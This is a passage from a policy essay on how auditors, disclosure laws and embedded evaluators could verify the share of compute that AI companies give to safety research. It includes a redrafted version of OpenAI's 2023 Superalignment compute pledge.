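That system is meant for parties that hardly trust each other. For one company's safety share, ordinary audits and software records that are hard to falsify may be enough, at least at first. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes both among the available methods, and lists the allocation of compute to training or inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Separating safety from capabilities research is harder, because both involve training and running models, and monitoring network cables can't reveal why a researcher trained a small model.

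People need to check for misclassified projects, for example by reading a sample of project descriptions, such as the roughly 30 that Dean and Larsen published. An auditor could also read the code and results of those projects.

Dean and Larsen worry most about failures that can happen without anyone lying, although they also list executives who deceive the auditor and staff who hide work from their own leadership. They expect the reports to prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and board who have to publish the numbers would want to be sure of them.

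### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that an auditor could still limit the error to about 6% with additional measures.

Their summary of this claim doesn't specify what the 6% is a share of. The most natural reading is 6% of all the company's compute, because they state the cap that way too. It could also mean each published figure is accurate to within 6% of its own value. The two readings differ only slightly for a cap but very widely for a safety share.

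| Reported figure, as a share of the fleet | Worst case if the error is 6% of the fleet | Worst case if the error is 6% of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research capped at 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Other research at 4% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Other research at 11% | 5% | 10.3% |

A cap on capabilities research can tolerate the larger error, six percentage points. A company that reported 15% and used 21% would still have cut that research by about two-thirds from the 64% in the first example. But six points is more than the 4% that the example company uses for other research. If an auditor could not guarantee a smaller error, the company could report 4% and have done no safety research.

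The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, because missed capabilities work could be hidden anywhere in the fleet. Suppose the company concealed capabilities work that used 6% of its fleet, spread evenly across everything it reported as something else, including idle chips. Other research would then use 0.7 percentage points less of the fleet than reported, and its share of research compute would fall from 5.9% to 4.5%. Hiding chips outside the fleet changes the share even less, since the company would need to conceal capabilities research equal to 20% of its reported fleet to lower the share to 4.5%.

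An auditor interested only in the safety share could also sample only from the 4% of fleet compute classified as safety. If it read 30 projects, drawn at random, weighted by compute, and found none misclassified, it could be 95% confident that no more than 9.5% of that compute was misclassified. The true safety share would then be at least 3.6% of the fleet, or 5.3% of research compute. If it read 300 projects and found none misclassified, the limit on misclassified compute would fall to about 1%. If three of the first 30 were capabilities work, the best estimate would be that 10% of the compute was misclassified, but anything from about 2% to 27% would be plausible, and the auditor would need a larger sample.

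A company can inflate its safety share only by putting the wrong work in one small category, which an auditor can examine closely. Verifying a cap is harder because the auditor has to search everywhere else. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as the split between training and inference aren't enough to catch covert AI development. That is a serious problem for a treaty but a smaller one for a safety share, because hidden capabilities work barely changes the share unless there is a lot of it.

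To measure safety's share, however, the auditor would have to check whether the work is safety research, because Dean and Larsen's category covers any research with minimal effects on capabilities. If half of the 4% were work on a translation app, an auditor checking a cap would correctly approve all of it, but safety's true share of research compute would be 2.9%. Lifland's description of the disclosures lists "safety R&D" as a separate category. With that category, the auditor could check that the same 30 projects were safety research and not capabilities work.

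### Liability for a false figure

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures through a channel with penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety frameworks that large AI developers have to publish under SB 53, a California law passed in 2025. Then they would move as soon as possible to something with "real liability", such as financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation.

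SB 53 is a weak deterrent on its own, because it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's safety compute costs at least $14 million a week by the estimate in the last section. Still, a statement in a legal document is harder to reinterpret than one in a blog post. If a company had written "20% of compute secured to date" into its framework, its lawyers would probably have asked what "secured" meant before publication.

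Other states' laws could help once a company's safety framework includes a figure for safety compute. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Auditors could test a promised share of compute, but the law gives them no reason to look at compute allocation if the framework doesn't promise one. A draft federal bill would have licensed auditors judge whether a company's measures were adequate for catastrophic risks. That might include judging whether a 4% share was enough, which nobody has a good method for doing.

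Financial disclosures carry more weight because investors can sue over materially false statements. This now applies to Anthropic, which went public in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). But a small misstatement of the safety share may not be material. Based on Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, one percentage point of research compute cost at least $59 million, or about 0.7% of its spending on compute and infrastructure. A company that reported a safety share of 6% when the true figure was 5% could argue that the difference would not have mattered to investors. A false claim about a cap on capabilities research would be much easier to sue over, because the cap would affect how soon the company had new products to sell.

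A third option is for developers to report to the government in confidence. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential reports summarising the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI models. Congress could also require these reports to show how developers divide compute between safety research and other work. Officials would then see the figures, but employees and researchers who had relied on a public pledge would not.

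Penalties that are too strong could discourage disclosure. Anthropic published its July figures voluntarily, and a company that could be sued over such figures might publish nothing, or describe its work too vaguely for any statement to be false. Dean and Larsen's requirement that each report include an error estimate and a list of unresolved discrepancies helps, because a company that reported "between 3% and 5%, with these projects in dispute" would have less to fear from an honest mistake. A legal duty to report would prevent companies from publishing nothing, but Fist's group is wary of using the law for this kind of information. It wants companies to share data on the automation of AI research voluntarily and would limit public mandates to how they manage the risks.

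### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and OpenAI has since announced that it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators", as Zvi Mowshowitz put it in *AI #197*.

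Embedded evaluators could learn things about compute that a fortnightly report would leave out. They could compare the budget with the job log, ask researchers whether they were waiting for chips, and find out which requests managers had refused and why. Kahn had to piece that together from anonymous sources after the Superalignment team had closed. An evaluator with access to the quarterly budget could have seen the problem in the autumn of 2023.

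They are well placed for only the first of Lifland's two checks, because someone working in San Francisco can't see chips that the company rents under another name. They also depend on the company for access, and it can decide what they may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

Evaluators also tend to be experts in testing models and may not know how to read a cloud contract. They have no particular reason to look at compute allocation unless their agreement with the company includes it, and METR's two questions about Anthropic didn't cover it. An agreement that covered compute would need to give evaluators the job log, the record of refused requests, and the right to publish the safety share even if the company disagreed with their classification.

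### The Superalignment pledge, rewritten

OpenAI could have written its 2023 pledge as follows so that others could check it. This wording assumes, as before, that OpenAI had 50,000 H100-equivalents running on 5 July 2023.

> On 5 July 2023 we had 50,000 H100-equivalents in operation, owned or rented. We pledge 20% of that capacity for four years, which is 350 million H100-equivalent GPU-hours. Chips on order do not count towards the total. The compute is for research on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. Training released models, improving their refusals and monitoring customers do not count. The Superalignment team will decide which jobs receive the compute, including jobs that other teams run. If we close the team, we will name a successor within 30 days, and the yearly amounts will not change. We will deliver at least 35 million GPU-hours by 4 July 2024, another 70 million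 by 4 July 2025, 105 million more by 4 July 2026 and the last 140 million by 4 July 2027. We will count GPU-hours when a job runs, not when we budget for it. Every three months we will publish the percentage of the year's amount that we have delivered and the number of requests from the team that we refused. An independent auditor will have access to the job log and will review 30 randomly chosen jobs each quarter.

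This version is more demanding than the original because it sets an amount for each year, which the original did not. The fourth year's amount is four times the first's, following Leike's view that the team would need most of the compute late. The new version is less demanding because it leaves out chips on order, which Leike said the original total included. If OpenAI had already ordered its next year's growth, as assumed earlier, counting those chips would raise the total to about 950 million GPU-hours. A company could choose either version, as long as it stated which.

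The yearly amounts would have started the argument years earlier. If the team got 1 to 2% of OpenAI's average fleet until it closed in mid-May 2024, as former colleagues told The New Yorker, it used about 7 to 15 million GPU-hours. The rewritten pledge required 35 million by early July. OpenAI could still have met that deadline by giving the successor team between 10% and 17% of its fleet for the last seven weeks, but it would have had to do so in public. The first quarterly report, in October 2023, would have shown that the team was far behind schedule before the attempt to remove Altman. It would also have helped settle whether the shortage began before November, on which Kahn's sources disagreed.

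### What a developer could object to

The most obvious objection is that the pledge reveals the size of the company's fleet, since anyone can divide 350 million GPU-hours by four years and then by 20%. OpenAI could avoid this by giving the number to the auditor and publishing only the percentage of each year's promised amount that it had delivered. Readers would then have to trust the auditor about the total, but a competitor would learn almost nothing. The more elaborate system of hashes and secure environments offers similar protection for the content of individual jobs.

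Disclosing the whole split every two weeks is more sensitive. Rivals might infer from a sudden rise in capabilities compute that a big training run had begun, so a company might reasonably want to publish those numbers some months late. Fist's group thinks that leading companies already understand most of each other's general methods, and that the public interest in how companies automate their research outweighs commercial worries, except about cutting-edge breakthroughs. A safety share seems less sensitive than either of those, because a competitor could probably do little with the knowledge that 6% of another company's research compute went to safety.

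A more serious drawback is the loss of flexibility, because a manager who has promised one team a fixed number of GPU-hours has to take any cuts from other teams. Companies constantly move chips between teams, even those of star researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for the AI researcher Noam Shazeer to return, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

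Supply can also fail. According to the same report, the startup Arcee's deal for computing capacity collapsed because a data centre was late, and rental prices for H100s on one-year contracts rose 60% over the past year. At $2 an hour, the fourth year of the rewritten pledge would cost $280 million. If prices rose by 60%, the same chips would be worth about $450 million, and the company would give up that much by not using them for something else. A pledge in dollars would protect the company from the price rise but leave the safety team with fewer chips.

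A pledge should be hard to drop, because it protects nobody if the company can abandon it whenever something more profitable comes along. But a fixed schedule can also waste compute. If the team has no good experiments in the spring of 2024, the rule that only used hours count would push it to run bad ones. The pledge could let the team carry up to a quarter of a year's amount into the next year. The team would have to ask for the delay and the company would have to publish the request, so that managers couldn't use the clause to take the chips away.

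The audit would take fairly little work. At 30 jobs a quarter, an auditor would read 120 a year. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports would require reading 780 a year, which would take three or four people working full time if each job took a day. Companies also have other reasons to build the log. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs one, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody was watching. The argument covers plans that don't mention compute, such as a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model internally.

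A company that still found the pledge too rigid could add a clause letting it suspend the yearly amounts, for example if a data centre failed or money suddenly ran short. It would have to announce the suspension within a week, give the reason and say when it expected to resume. Under such a clause, OpenAI would have had to tell the public in 2023 or 2024 that it was giving the team less than planned, when the team's researchers could still have used that information to decide whether to stay.
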